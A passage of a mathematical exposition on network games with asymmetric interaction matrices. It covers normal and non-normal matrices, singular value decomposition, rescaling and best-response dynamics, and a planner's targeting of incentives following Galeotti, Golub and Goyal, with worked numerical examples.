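To check the formula, give player 0 on the directed ring an incentive of 1 and everyone else 0. Each of the four projections has a squared size of 1/4, so

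‖a‖² = (4 + 0.8 + 0.44 + 0.8)/4 = 1.51.

Solving the best-response equations directly gives actions of 1.07, 0.13, 0.27 and 0.53 for players 0 to 3, and their squares also sum to 1.51.

If λ = x + yi, the squared distance is

|1 − βλ|² = (1 − βx)² + β²y².

The real part x works like an eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix. The imaginary part y increases the distance, and so reduces amplification, whatever the sign of β. The sign of β alone therefore no longer determines whether the game amplifies a component. On a directed ring of five, the wave with one cycle has eigenvalue 0.31 + 0.95i. Its factor has size 1.03 when β = 0.5 but 0.93 when β = 0.8, so stronger complementarity turns slight amplification into damping. In a symmetric game, if complementarity amplifies a component, stronger complementarity amplifies it more.

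### One player imitates, the other opposes

Suppose player 1 does more when player 2 does more, but player 2 does less when player 1 does more. We can represent this with g12 = 1 and g21 = −1. The matrix G is then antisymmetric (g_ij = −g_ji) and therefore normal. Its eigenvalues are i and −i, so with β = 0.5 both factors have size 0.89, and every pattern of incentives shrinks to 0.89 times its original size.

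With b = (3, 2), the actions are (3.2, 0.4). Player 1 does slightly more than they would alone and player 2 does much less, and the action vector has length 3.22, compared with 3.61 for b. An increase by player 2 leads player 1 to do more, which leads player 2 to do less, so feedback always works against the original change. Reversing the sign of β makes player 2 the imitator and player 1 the opponent, but the amount of damping stays the same.

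Similarly, for an antisymmetric matrix of any size, the action vector is never longer than the incentive vector. In the sum Σ_i Σ_j g_ij a_i a_j, the term for each ordered pair cancels the term for the reversed pair, so a · Ga = 0. Taking the inner product of a with both sides of a − βGa = b then gives ‖a‖² = a · b, which is at most ‖a‖‖b‖, so ‖a‖ ≤ ‖b‖. In a symmetric network with at least one link, by contrast, the game always amplifies some pattern.

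### One-way influence between two players

Now let player 1 respond to player 2 with strength βg12 = 2, while player 2 ignores player 1. The equilibrium is

a1 = b1 + 2b2, a2 = b2.

Both eigenvalues of G are 0, so both amplification factors are 1/(1 − 0) = 1. Yet incentives of (0, 1) produce actions of (2, 1), a vector 2.24 times as long. The largest possible ratio of the actions' length to the incentives' length is 2.41, for incentives proportional to (0.38, 0.92). The smallest is 0.41, below the floor of one half, for incentives proportional to (0.92, −0.38).

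The eigenvalues are correct, but the matrix has too few eigenvectors. Multiplying (v1, v2) by βG gives (2v2, 0), which is a multiple of (v1, v2) only if v2 = 0. The only eigenvectors are therefore multiples of (1, 0), for which the factor is indeed 1. No incentive vector with b2 ≠ 0 is a combination of these eigenvectors, so we cannot use the factors to determine how player 2's incentive affects equilibrium actions.

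A weak return link supplies the missing eigenvector but doesn't solve the problem. If player 2 responds to player 1 with strength 0.005, the eigenvalues of βG are 0.1 and −0.1, the eigenvectors are (20, 1) and (20, −1), and the factors are 1.11 and 0.91. The incentives (0, 1) are now a mixture of two long vectors that almost cancel:

(0, 1) = 0.5·(20, 1) − 0.5·(20, −1).

The game enlarges the first vector by 11 percent and shrinks the second by 9 percent. Their first entries, 10 and −10, become 11.11 and −9.09, so they no longer cancel but sum to 2.02. The largest possible amplification is 2.44, although both factors are close to 1. This could not happen with perpendicular eigenvectors, because then no component of b could be longer than b itself.

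The angle between the eigenvectors in this example is less than six degrees. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025), which compares cyclic and one-directional circuits of neurons, uses this angle as a rough measure of non-normality, with smaller angles indicating stronger temporary growth of disturbances. Temporary growth also occurs in the rounds of best responses. If player 2 starts one unit away from equilibrium in the original one-way pair, one round later player 2 is at equilibrium but player 1 is two units away. After another round, both are at equilibrium. The spectral radius of zero implies that the error eventually disappears, but it doesn't capture the initial doubling.

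The error is guaranteed to shrink in every round if the largest factor by which βG can stretch any vector is less than 1. This is one of the convergence conditions that *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes from Parise and Ozdaglar's work. For symmetric and other normal matrices, this factor equals the spectral radius. In the one-way pair, the spectral radius is 0 and the factor is 2.

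The discrepancy is larger in long chains. Suppose ten players stand in a line and each responds to the next with strength 2. All the eigenvalues are 0, but a one-unit increase in the last player's action raises the first player's by 2⁹ = 512 units. If the last player also responded to the first, a strength of 1/512 would bring the spectral radius to 1 and stop the rounds from settling. Cutting one link of the directed ring of four turns it into a chain. With β = 0.5, every eigenvalue factor becomes 1, but the largest amplification only falls from 2 to 1.59.

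One-way influence can also make the most active player different from the most influential one. In a symmetric game where everyone has an incentive of 1, each player's action equals the effect of one more unit of that player's incentive on the total action. In the one-way pair, the actions are (3, 1), but an extra unit of incentive raises the total by 1 if player 1 receives it and by 3 if player 2 does, so the more active player has the smaller effect. Golub notes that a player's action depends on walks in one direction through the network, while the player's effect on the total depends on walks in the opposite direction.

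### The singular value decomposition

Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020), in their *Supplement to "Targeting Interventions in Networks"*, deal with asymmetric matrices by using two sets of patterns, one for incentives and one for actions. They write

I − βG = XSYᵀ,

which is the singular value decomposition of I − βG. The columns x_k of X are perpendicular and have length 1, and so are the columns y_k of Y. The diagonal matrix S contains the singular values s_k, none of which is negative. Every square matrix has such a decomposition. The x_k are eigenvectors of (I − βG)(I − βG)ᵀ, the y_k are eigenvectors of (I − βG)ᵀ(I − βG), and both matrices have eigenvalues s_k². They are symmetric, so the spectral theorem applies to them even though it does not apply to G.

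Substituting the decomposition into (I − βG)a = b and multiplying by Xᵀ gives SYᵀa = Xᵀb, or, one component at a time,

y_k · a = (x_k · b) / s_k.

The incentive term in this equation appears squared in the supplement, but the rest of the argument there uses it unsquared. Incentives along x_k thus produce actions along y_k, multiplied by 1/s_k, so the smallest singular value gives the largest amplification. The supplement lists singular values from largest to smallest, so the most amplified pattern comes last, although the supplement calls it the first principal component.

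For the one-way pair,

(I − βG)(I − βG)ᵀ has rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1).

Its eigenvalues are 3 ± 2√2, or 5.83 and 0.17, and their square roots are the singular values, 2.41 and 0.41.

| Incentive pattern | Action pattern | Singular value | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.38, 0.92) | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| (0.92, −0.38) | (0.38, −0.92) | 2.41 | 0.41 |

The incentives (3, 2) have projections 3.00 and 2.01 onto the two incentive patterns. Multiplying these projections by the amplifications gives 7.23 and 0.83. Weighting the action patterns by these two numbers and adding them gives actions of (7, 2), the same actions that the best responses give.

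The most amplified pattern of incentives falls mostly on player 2 and produces most of the action at player 1. In a symmetric game, a component has the same shape in the incentives and in the actions, so we can read it as a group of players who rise and fall together. Here we need two patterns, one for where an incentive has the most effect and one for where that effect appears.

The patterns also depend on β. Changing the strength of the interaction leaves the eigenvectors of G unchanged but usually changes the singular vectors of I − βG. If we reduce βg12 from 2 to 0.5, the most amplified incentive pattern changes from (0.38, 0.92) to (0.62, 0.79), and its amplification falls from 2.41 to 1.28. If we instead change βg12 from 2 to −2, the amplifications remain 2.41 and 0.41, but the incentive patterns become (0.38, −0.92) and (0.92, 0.38). Moving from complements to substitutes therefore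 produces new patterns, whereas in a symmetric game it reverses the ranking of the same patterns.

For a normal matrix, the singular values contain nothing new. Write G = UΛU*, where U* is the transpose of U with the signs of all imaginary parts reversed. Then I − βG = U(I − βΛ)U*, and since U*U = I,

(I − βG)(I − βG)ᵀ = U |I − βΛ|² U*,

where the middle matrix has the numbers |1 − βλ_k|² on its diagonal. The singular values are their square roots, |1 − βλ_k|. On the directed ring with β = 0.5 they are 0.5, 1.12, 1.5 and 1.12, whose reciprocals are the factor sizes in the first table. For other matrices, the smallest singular value can be far below the smallest |1 − βλ_k| but never above it, so eigenvalues can understate the largest amplification but cannot overstate it.

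A small singular value also makes predictions sensitive to small errors. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each estimate the incentives or the links, calculate the equilibrium from their own estimates and carry out their part of it. The paper proves that even if the players' estimates differ only slightly, their actual costs can exceed the costs they predicted by any amount. The risk is greatest when I − βG has a small singular value, as in the paper's example of a cycle with weights close to 1. On our directed ring with β = 0.95, the smallest singular value is 0.05, so an error of 0.1 in everyone's estimated incentive changes everyone's calculated action by 2. The ring's eigenvalues would also reveal this danger, but it would not show up in the eigenvalues of a long one-way chain.

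### Matrices that become symmetric after rescaling

Some matrices are asymmetric only because of the units in which we measure actions. Suppose each player responds to the average of their neighbours' actions, so player i, with d_i neighbours, gives each one weight 1/d_i. The links run both ways, but the two weights on a link differ when the players it joins have different numbers of neighbours. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008) uses this row-normalised matrix to model people who repeatedly adopt the average of their neighbours' opinions or behaviour.

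Let A_ij be 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Multiplying player i's best response by √d_i gives

√d_i a_i = √d_i b_i + β Σ_j [A_ij / √(d_i d_j)] √d_j a_j.

In terms of the rescaled actions √d_i a_i, the weight between i and j is A_ij/√(d_i d_j), which is the same in both directions. Rescaling doesn't change eigenvalues, so those of the original matrix are also real. The original matrix also has a full set of eigenvectors, and the game multiplies each by 1/(1 − βλ), as in a symmetric game. However, the eigenvectors are perpendicular only if we give player i weight d_i in the inner product.

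In the star with four outer players, the centre responds to the average of the outer players, and each outer player responds to the centre. The eigenvalue 1 has eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the eigenvalue −1 has eigenvector (1, −1, −1, −1, −1). The ordinary inner product of these vectors is −3, but with a weight of 4 on the centre and 1 on each outer player it is 4 − 4 = 0. The other three eigenvalues are 0. If the centre has an incentive of 1 and the outer players have none, the incentive vector is half the sum of the first two eigenvectors. With β = 0.5, the factors for these eigenvectors are 2 and 2/3, so the centre chooses 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 and each outer player chooses 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

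The same weights determine how much each player's preferences count when players mainly want to match their neighbours. In the coordination game from the section on the ring, the constant pattern has a factor of 1, and all the other factors go to zero as β approaches 1. Everyone's action then approaches the average of the players' favourite actions, weighted by number of neighbours. In the star, the centre's favourite counts for one half and each outer player's for one eighth. Golub and Jackson derive the same weights for repeated averaging. But repeated averaging on the star would never settle, because the centre and the outer players would keep exchanging opinions. This doesn't happen in the game because players keep some weight on their own favourites.

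Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, identify exactly which matrices we can make symmetric by rescaling. The two weights on every link must have the same sign, and neither can be zero unless both are. In addition, multiplying the weights round any cycle of players must give the same product in both directions. For three players, this means

g12 g23 g31 = g13 g32 g21.

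The sign condition rules out one-way links and pairs in which one player imitates and the other opposes. The condition on products requires a consistent ranking of the players. If the link between Anna and Ben matters more to Anna, and the link between Ben and Carla matters more to Ben, then any link between Anna and Carla must matter more to Anna. A network without cycles, such as a star, automatically meets the condition on products. A triangle with weights of 1 clockwise and 0.5 anticlockwise fails it, since the products are 1 and 0.125, but is still normal because every player has the same position. The only normal matrices that meet both conditions are the symmetric ones, because the conditions guarantee real eigenvalues and a normal matrix with real eigenvalues is symmetric.

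Being rescalable is little help if the scales are very different. The pair with strengths 2 and 0.005 is rescalable because measuring player 2's action in units one twentieth the size makes both strengths 0.1. The largest amplification is 1.11 in these units, but one original unit of player 2's action now counts as twenty. In the original units, the largest amplification is 2.44. For the row-normalised star, the scales differ only by a factor of two, and at β = 0.5 the largest amplification is 2.26 in the original units and 2 in the rescaled ones.

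### What rescaling does to welfare

When players have no effect on each other's payoffs beyond the interaction term, player i's equilibrium payoff is a_i²/2, whether or not G is symmetric. Total payoff is therefore half the squared length of the action vector. After rescaling, half the squared length is Σ_i d_i a_i²/2, which counts the payoff of a player with four neighbours four times.

This can reverse a comparison, for example between an incentive of 1 for the centre alone and an incentive of 0.8 for each outer player in the row-normalised star with β = 0.5.

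| Who has the incentive | Centre's action | Each outer player's action | Total payoff | Total after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre only | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 4.44 |
| Outer players only | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.42 | 2.84 |

The second arrangement gives the players a higher total payoff, but the first has a much higher rescaled total. We can compare total payoffs without changing the weights by using the singular value decomposition in the original units, where total payoff is half of Σ_k (x_k · b)²/s_k².

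Golub raises a similar problem for players whose costs rise at different rates. Suppose player i's cost is γ_i a_i²/2. Dividing the payoff by γ_i restores the standard form, but it also changes how much player i counts in the total. If the original interaction weights are symmetric, we can avoid this by measuring player i's action as √γ_i a_i. The cost is then half the square of the new action, and the weights remain symmetric. Only the units of action change, so every payoff stays the same. If the original weights are asymmetric, we generally cannot make them symmetric without changing the payoffs.

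Asymmetry also changes how much the players lose by acting independently. The price of anarchy is the highest total payoff that a planner could achieve by choosing everyone's actions, divided by the total payoff in equilibrium, for the incentives that make this ratio largest. For symmetric games with equal costs, Golub shows that it equals

(1 − ρ)² / (1 − 2ρ),

where ρ is the spectral radius of βG and must be below one half. What replaces this formula in asymmetric games is one of the open questions in that essay.

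A two-player example shows that the spectral radius alone cannot determine the loss. Suppose player 1 responds to player 2 with strength 0.5 and player 2 ignores player 1. Then ρ = 0, and the formula gives a ratio of 1, or no loss. But if b = (1, 0), player 2 does nothing in equilibrium and the total payoff is 0.5. A planner would have player 2 do 0.67 units to benefit player 1, and player 1 do 1.33, for a total payoff of 0.67. The ratio is therefore 1.33, and it is arbitrarily close to 1.33 when player 2 has a small enough positive incentive. The loss arises because player 2 gets nothing in return for helping player 1. The eigenvalues of G don't reflect this loss because they depend only on influence that returns to its source.

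### Taking turns without symmetry

In the section on public goods, when players moved one at a time, each move increased a potential function, so play could not cycle. Bayer and colleagues show that a quadratic function with the same best responses as the game exists only if the matrix is symmetric or can be made symmetric by rescaling. Without such a function, play may not converge even when players move one at a time.

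In one of their examples, a host and a parasite would each choose 1 if the other did nothing. The host adds 2 units for each unit of the parasite's activity, and the parasite cuts back by 0.5 for each unit of the host's. From (1, 0), with the host listed first, the parasite moves to 0.5, the host rises to 2, the parasite drops to 0, and the host returns to 1. The cycle then repeats, so they never reach the equilibrium, (1.5, 0.25).

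In another example, three players in a directed ring each choose 1 minus the action of the player they respond to. The only equilibrium is 0.5 for everyone, but if the players start at (1, 0, 0) and take turns in a certain order, they return to (1, 0, 0) after six moves. The game passes Bramoullé and colleagues' uniqueness test for asymmetric networks, which uses the average of G and its transpose and allows substitution up to twice as strong as this. So players who take turns may not reach an equilibrium even when it is unique. The cycle disappears if each player offsets even slightly less than the other's full action.

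Bayer and colleagues also prove that players who take turns adjusting their actions reach equilibrium whenever the matrix of absolute interaction weights has a spectral radius below 1. This covers all networks without directed cycles, such as cities along a river, because their eigenvalues are all zero. The cities reach equilibrium however strongly each one responds to those upstream, although the effects can grow very large downstream.

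When influence is nearly mutual, a potential function still works approximately. Rokade and colleagues use the function from the public goods section with the average of g_ij and g_ji in place of each weight. When one player moves, the change in this function differs from the change in that player's payoff by at most

α = (L²/2) |β| max_i Σ_j |g_ij − g_ji|,

where L is the length of the longest interval of actions open to any player. Suppose players take turns but move only when they can gain more than α plus some small amount ε. Every move then raises the function by at least ε. Since the function has a maximum, the moves must stop, and at that point nobody can gain more than α + ε by changing their own action.

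This result is useful only when α is small compared with the payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, four friends have link weights between 0.90 and 0.99 and choose actions between −1 and 1. With β = 1, α is 0.33, while payoffs can be as high as 3.30. The interaction is too strong for the usual convergence conditions to hold, so even a rough guarantee is valuable. In the directed ring of three, with actions between 0 and 1, α is 1, but no player can gain more than 0.5 by changing their action in the quadratic version of the game. The guarantee is uninformative there because it holds for every list of actions.

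Symmetry also makes uniqueness easier to check. When actions cannot fall below zero, the equilibrium is unique for every list of incentives if and only if the part of I − βG belonging to every possible group of players has a positive determinant. For a symmetric matrix, this is equivalent to all the eigenvalues of I − βG being positive, which a computer can check quickly. Jin, Naghizadeh and Liu (2023), in *Structured Network Games*, point out that for asymmetric matrices the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it in time that grows only as a power of the number of players. They propose a stricter test that divides the players into communities and uses a much smaller matrix. In their experiments it took 2 percent of the computing time, but it rejects some games that do have a unique equilibrium.

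The table compares the classes of interaction matrix. The amplifications are in the original units of action.

| Matrix | How to recognise it | Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | Amplification | Does the sign of β fix the ranking? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | g_ij = g_ji | Real; perpendicular | 1/(1 − βλ) | Yes | Undirected ring |
| Rescalable | Matching signs on every link; equal products in both directions round every cycle | Real; perpendicular after rescaling | 1/(1 − βλ) along each eigenvector; mixtures can exceed the largest factor | Yes, for the eigenvectors | Star whose players respond to their neighbours' average |
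| Normal | GGᵀ = GᵀG | Possibly complex; perpendicular | 1/\|1 − βλ\|, possibly with a shift | Not if eigenvalues are complex | Directed ring |
| General | No special condition | Possibly complex; possibly too few eigenvectors | 1/s, with different patterns for incentives and actions | No | One-way pair |

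## A planner changing incentives in an eleven-player network

So far, the players' incentives have been fixed. Now suppose a planner, such as a city council or the head of a firm, can change them before the game begins. The planner has a limited budget and must decide whose incentive to change, in which direction and by how much, knowing that every change will spread through the network. Galeotti and colleagues introduced the principal components to solve this problem.

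### The planner's problem

Write b̂ for the incentives at the start and b for the incentives the planner chooses. The cost of the change must stay within the budget C:

Σ_i (b_i − b̂_i)² ≤ C.

Doubling one player's change quadruples its cost, so it usually pays to spread the budget over many players.

The planner wants to maximize the total payoff in equilibrium. If players affect each other only through the interaction term, this total is half the sum of the squared actions. Galeotti and colleagues consider any game in which the total is w Σ_i a_i² for some constant w. We take w = ½ until we reach a game where w is negative.

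For a given average action, this objective is higher when actions are more unequal, because the average squared action equals the square of the average action plus the variance of the actions. A planner who maximizes total payoff may therefore lower some players' incentives even though raising them would cost no more.

### The best plan, one component at a time

Let p_k = u_k · b̂ be the initial incentives' projection onto component k, and let y_k be the planner's change along that component. The game multiplies component k by 1/(1 − βλ_k), so its contribution to the sum of squared actions grows by the square of that factor,

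α_k = 1/(1 − βλ_k)².

Because the components are perpendicular and have length 1, both the total payoff and the cost split into separate terms. The planner's problem becomes

maximise w Σ_k α_k (p_k + y_k)² subject to Σ_k y_k² ≤ C.

A small increase in y_k raises the total payoff at the rate 2wα_k(p_k + y_k) and uses up the budget at the rate 2y_k. In the best plan, the ratio of these two rates must be the same for every component, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving money from one component to another. Call the common ratio μ. Then wα_k(p_k + y_k) = μy_k, and solving for y_k gives

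y_k / p_k = wα_k / (μ − wα_k).

The number μ is the shadow price of the budget, the rate at which the highest attainable total payoff rises as the budget grows. To find it, substitute the formula into the budget constraint:

Σ_k p_k² [wα_k / (μ − wα_k)]² = C.

This equation can have several solutions, but only one gives the best plan. Reversing the sign of y_k leaves the cost unchanged, and when w is positive, the payoff is always higher if y_k enlarges the existing pattern than if it shrinks it. So y_k has the same sign as p_k, which requires μ to exceed wα_k for every k. Above the largest wα_k, the left side of the equation falls steadily as μ rises, so exactly one value of μ fits the budget.

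This is Theorem 1 of Galeotti and colleagues, who state it using cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The plan's similarity to u_k, divided by the initial incentives' similarity to u_k, is proportional to wα_k/(μ − wα_k). They assume that no p_k is zero so that the ratio of similarities is always defined.

Corollary 1 follows because α_k depends on k only through βλ_k. Under complements, the proportional change y_k/p_k falls steadily from the first component to the last. Under substitutes, the order reverses. This ranking applies to proportional changes, not amounts of money. If the initial incentives consist almost entirely of u2, a planner with a small budget will spend most of it on u2, even under complements.

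If the planner knows only the expected values of the incentives and can shift each incentive by a fixed amount, the best plan is the same as if the expected values were the true ones. This is because the uncertainty adds a term to the expected sum of squares that no fixed shift can change.

### Two players again

In the two-player game with b̂ = (3, 2) and β = −0.5, α is 4/9 for the sum pattern and 4 for the difference pattern. With a budget of 0.3125, the shadow price is 4.67, and the formula gives increases of 5 percent in the sum pattern and 75 percent in the difference pattern. The average incentive rises from 2.5 to 2.625, and each player's deviation from that average grows from 0.5 to 0.875, so the new incentives are (3.5, 1.75).

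| β | Budget | Change in incentives | Share of budget spent on the difference | Actions | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | | (5.33, 4.67) | 25.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3125 | (0.40, 0.39) | under 0.1% | (6.13, 5.45) | 33.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | (0.72, 0.69) | under 0.1% | (6.76, 6.07) | 41.3 |
| −0.5 | 0 | none | | (2.67, 0.67) | 3.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.3125 | (0.50, −0.25) | 90% | (3.50, 0) | 6.1 |
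| −0.5 | 1 | (0.86, −0.51) | 94% | (4.15, −0.59) | 8.8 |

Under complements, the planner raises the incentives of players 1 and 2 by nearly the same amount, because each player's extra activity encourages the other. Under substitutes, the planner cuts player 2's incentive rather than raising both, because each player's extra activity discourages the other. The cut leads player 1 to do more, which leads player 2 to do still less. All the gain goes to player 1, while player 2's payoff falls from 0.22 to zero at the middle budget.

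In the last row, player 2's action is negative. Galeotti and colleagues note that if actions start out positive, they stay positive as long as the budget is below some limit, which is 0.3125 in this game. If actions cannot fall below zero, the formula no longer gives the best plan above that limit. With a budget of 1, the planner should then spend everything on player 1. The incentives become (4, 2), player 2 stops acting, and the total payoff is 8. The plan in the table would yield only 7.4, because it spends money on lowering player 2's incentive more than is needed to stop player 2 from acting.

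### Very small and very large budgets

As the budget shrinks to zero, the shadow price grows without limit, and the ratios between the proportional changes approach the ratios between the corresponding α_k. In the two-player game, the proportional change in the favoured pattern approaches nine times that in the other. Galeotti and colleagues show in the 2019 version of their paper that the same limiting ratios hold for any smooth cost function that treats players alike, has no interactions between players' changes near zero and has a positive second derivative there. The sum of fourth powers, for example, fails the last condition.

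As the budget grows, the shadow price μ falls towards the largest wα_k. The denominator μ − wα_k for that component goes to zero, so almost the whole budget goes to it. The plan approaches √C·u1 under complements and √C·u_n under substitutes, with the sign that matches the initial incentives' projection. Proposition 1 consists of the small- and large-budget limits.

The ring of 14 is an extreme example under substitutes. Suppose every incentive is 1 and β = −0.4, so the initial incentives have no projection onto the alternating wave. Theorem 1 excludes this case, but we can solve it directly. With a budget of 0.14, the planner could raise everyone's incentive by 0.1, which would increase the total payoff from 2.16 to 2.61. The best plan instead raises every second player's incentive by about 0.11 and lowers the others' by about 0.09. The first group's actions rise from 0.56 to 1.06, the others'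 fall from 0.56 to 0.07, and the total payoff reaches 3.94. Because the players are identical at the start, favouring the other half would work equally well.

### Eleven players and two hubs

Galeotti and colleagues use an eleven-player network as their main example, in which a middle player connects two hubs. The planner's budget is 500, about 125 times the squared length of the initial incentive vector. With β = 0.1, the best plan closely follows the first eigenvector and raises everyone's incentive, the hubs' most. With β = −0.1, the best plan follows the last eigenvector, raising some players' incentives and lowering their neighbours'.

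Suppose each hub has four outer players with no other links, and every incentive starts at 0.6. The two largest eigenvalues are then 2.45 and 2, and the two smallest are −2 and −2.45.

| Player | Entry in u1 | Change, β = 0.1 | Entry in u11 | Change, β = −0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each hub | 0.50 | 11.0 | −0.50 | −10.7 |
| Middle player | 0.41 | 8.8 | 0.41 | 9.0 |
| Each outer player | 0.20 | 4.7 | 0.20 | 4.9 |

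In both games, more than 99 percent of the budget goes to the component with the largest factor. Under substitutes, the hubs' actions fall to about −14, which makes sense only if a negative action has a meaning, such as selling instead of buying. In any connected network under substitutes, a large enough budget makes some actions negative, because u_n has entries of both signs.

### How large the budget must be

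Galeotti and colleagues call a plan simple if it changes incentives by exactly √C·u1 under complements or √C·u_n under substitutes. A simple plan requires no knowledge of the initial incentives apart from the sign of one projection. Proposition 2 gives a budget above which such a plan is nearly as good as the best one. For w > 0, complements and any ε > 0, if

C > (2‖b̂‖²/ε) · [α2/(α1 − α2)]²,

then the best plan's total payoff is less than 1 + ε times the simple plan's, and the cosine similarity between the two plans exceeds √(1 − ε). Under substitutes, α_n replaces α1 and α_{n−1} replaces α2.

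The condition is sufficient but often far from necessary. In the two-player game with β = 0.5, it requires a budget of 41 to guarantee that the simple plan comes within 1 percent of the best total, but the simple plan is already within 0.01 percent at a budget of 0.3125. In the eleven-player network above, the condition requires a budget of about 5,300 to guarantee a total within 10 percent of the best. A budget of 500 is enough in that example because equal incentives have no projection onto u2, which has opposite signs on the two sides of the network. The bound is higher because it must also cover incentives that differ sharply between the two sides.

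### The spectral gap and the bottom gap

Under complements, the bound is large when the spectral gap, λ1 − λ2, is small. This happens when a network consists of two communities with few or weak links between them. The eigenvalue λ2 is the maximum of Σ_i Σ_j g_ij v(i)v(j) over unit vectors perpendicular to u1. Giving one community positive entries and the other negative ones lowers this sum only through the links between them. If those links are few or weak, λ2 is close to λ1, and the game amplifies a difference between the communities almost as much as a change they share.

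For example, suppose that ten players form two groups of five. Each player has a link of weight 1 to every other member of their group and a link of weight 0.2 to one player in the other group. The two largest eigenvalues are 4.2 and 3.8. A cohesive network, for comparison, has equal links between all ten players, with weights that also make λ1 equal to 4.2. All its other eigenvalues are −0.47. Let β = 1/7, so that βλ1 = 0.6, and suppose that incentives start at 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. The table gives the change for a member of the second group as a percentage of the change for a member of the first.

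| Budget | Two communities | Cohesive network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 13% | 75% |
| 50 | 44% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 87% | 99% |

The simple plan treats both groups equally. In the cohesive network, the best plan comes close to this at a budget of 50, but in the divided network it still noticeably favours the first group at a budget of 5,000. For the same ε, the bound in Proposition 2 is about 400 times as large for the divided network as for the cohesive one.

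Under substitutes, the bottom gap, λ_{n−1} − λ_n, plays the same role. It is small when two very different divisions of the players each put most links between the two sides. Galeotti and colleagues compare two graphs that look much alike. The first is bipartite, so one division puts every link between the two sides, and its lowest eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64. Any pattern perpendicular to this perfect division must give many neighbours the same sign, so the second-best division is much worse. The second graph isn't bipartite, and its lowest eigenvalues are −2.62 and −2.30. Since even the best division leaves some neighbours on the same side, another can do nearly as well.

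With β = −0.1, the budget bound is over twenty times as large for the second graph as for the first. In the second graph, the planner's choice between the two divisions depends heavily on the initial incentives, even at fairly large budgets. On a ring with an odd number of players, the lowest eigenvalue occurs twice, so the bottom gap is zero. The planner then enlarges whatever mixture of the two lowest patterns the initial incentives contain, and that mixture matters however large the budget is.

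### Other goals

If the planner wants to maximise total action instead of total payoff, one more unit of b_i raises the objective by player i's Katz–Bonacich centrality. With quadratic costs, the best changes are proportional to these centralities at any budget, whatever the initial incentives. The goal can matter more than the budget, as in the star with four outer players and equal incentives of 1. The table gives the change in the centre's incentive per unit increase in an outer player's.

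| Goal | β = 0.25 | β = −0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total action, any budget | 1.60 | 0 |
| Total payoff, very small budget | 1.86 | −1 |
| Total payoff, very large budget | 2 | −2 |

When actions are substitutes, a planner who wants more activity does not change the centre's incentive, because extra activity there would discourage four neighbours. A planner who wants a higher total payoff cuts the centre's incentive. But the centre's action is already zero at β = −0.25, so if actions cannot be negative, this cut has no effect and even the small-budget formula fails.

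In some games, high actions indicate unmet need, and w is negative. In the local public good game of Galeotti and colleagues, residents clear snow near their homes and also benefit from their neighbours' work. Each resident loses half the square of the remaining shortfall and half the square of their own effort. At a best response, effort equals the shortfall, so player i's payoff is −a_i² and w = −1. Each unit of municipal services the planner provides to a resident lowers that resident's incentive by half a unit.

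Suppose there are two residents, each benefits fully from the other's work, and b̂ = (3, 2). This is our game with β = −0.5. With a budget of 0.25, the formula removes 10 percent of the average incentive and 50 percent of the difference, so b becomes (2.5, 2). All the services go to the resident with the greater need, and the actions move from (2.67, 0.67) to (2, 1). The planner again makes the largest proportional change to the difference pattern, but now shrinks it. Once the budget reaches ‖b̂‖², here 13, the planner can bring every incentive to zero. (The published condition for this compares C with the length of b̂, when it should be the squared length.)

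Some harms do not affect anyone's best response. In the smoking example of Galeotti and colleagues, friends encourage each other to smoke, and each unit of smoking also lowers every other person's payoff by γ. If everyone's link weights add up to 1, total smoking depends only on the first component, so this harm changes the planner's formula for that component alone. The payoffs imply that the planner lowers the average incentive if the harm one unit does to others, (n − 1)γ, exceeds the initial average action. The paper's condition sets this threshold twice as high because its formula gives squared actions a weight of 1 instead of one half. Under either condition, the planner still enlarges all the other components.

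### Other costs and one-way changes

If costs are linear, so that the planner must keep Σ_i |b_i − b̂_i| within C, the best plan changes only one player's incentive. The total payoff is a convex function of the incentives, so mixing two plans never does better than the better of the two. Every affordable plan is a mixture of plans that spend the whole budget on one player, so one of those must be best. With a large budget, Galeotti and colleagues show that the target is the player with the highest value of

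Σ_k α_k u_k(i)².

In the star with β = 0.25, this is 2.22 for the centre and 1.31 for an outer player, so the planner chooses the centre. The target need not be the player with the highest Katz–Bonacich centrality.

Quadratic costs can arise from ordinary payments. Galeotti and colleagues describe a game in which each node is a large population whose members each decide whether to adopt a technology. People differ in their cost of adopting. Those who are almost indifferent need the smallest payments to adopt, and each further person needs a slightly larger one. The total cost is therefore proportional to the square of the shift in the population's incentive.

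A planner may also be able to move incentives in only one direction. A government can make education easier to obtain, for example, but would hardly want to make it harder. Kor and Zhou (2021), in *Multi-activity Influence and Intervention*, show that finding the best plan under this restriction is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The difficulty disappears under complements with quadratic costs if no initial incentive is negative. The best plan without the restriction is then a sum of terms (I − βG)⁻²ᵗb̂ with positive weights, for t = 1, 2, 3, …. None of these terms has a negative entry, so the plan never lowers anyone's incentive. Under substitutes, the restriction matters because the best plan without it often lowers some incentives.

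### Equilibrium and the best possible actions

Changing incentives raises payoffs partly because it makes acting more rewarding. To measure what players lose by acting independently, keep b fixed and suppose that the planner can choose the actions directly. If there are no other externalities, the total payoff is

b·a + β a·Ga − a·a/2.

Setting the derivatives of the total payoff to zero gives a = b + 2βGa. The network effect is twice as strong as in the best responses because the planner counts the effect of i's action on the neighbours as well as the effect of their actions on i. The factor on component k is therefore 1/(1 − 2βλ_k) if every 2βλ_k is below 1. Otherwise, the total payoff may have no maximum.

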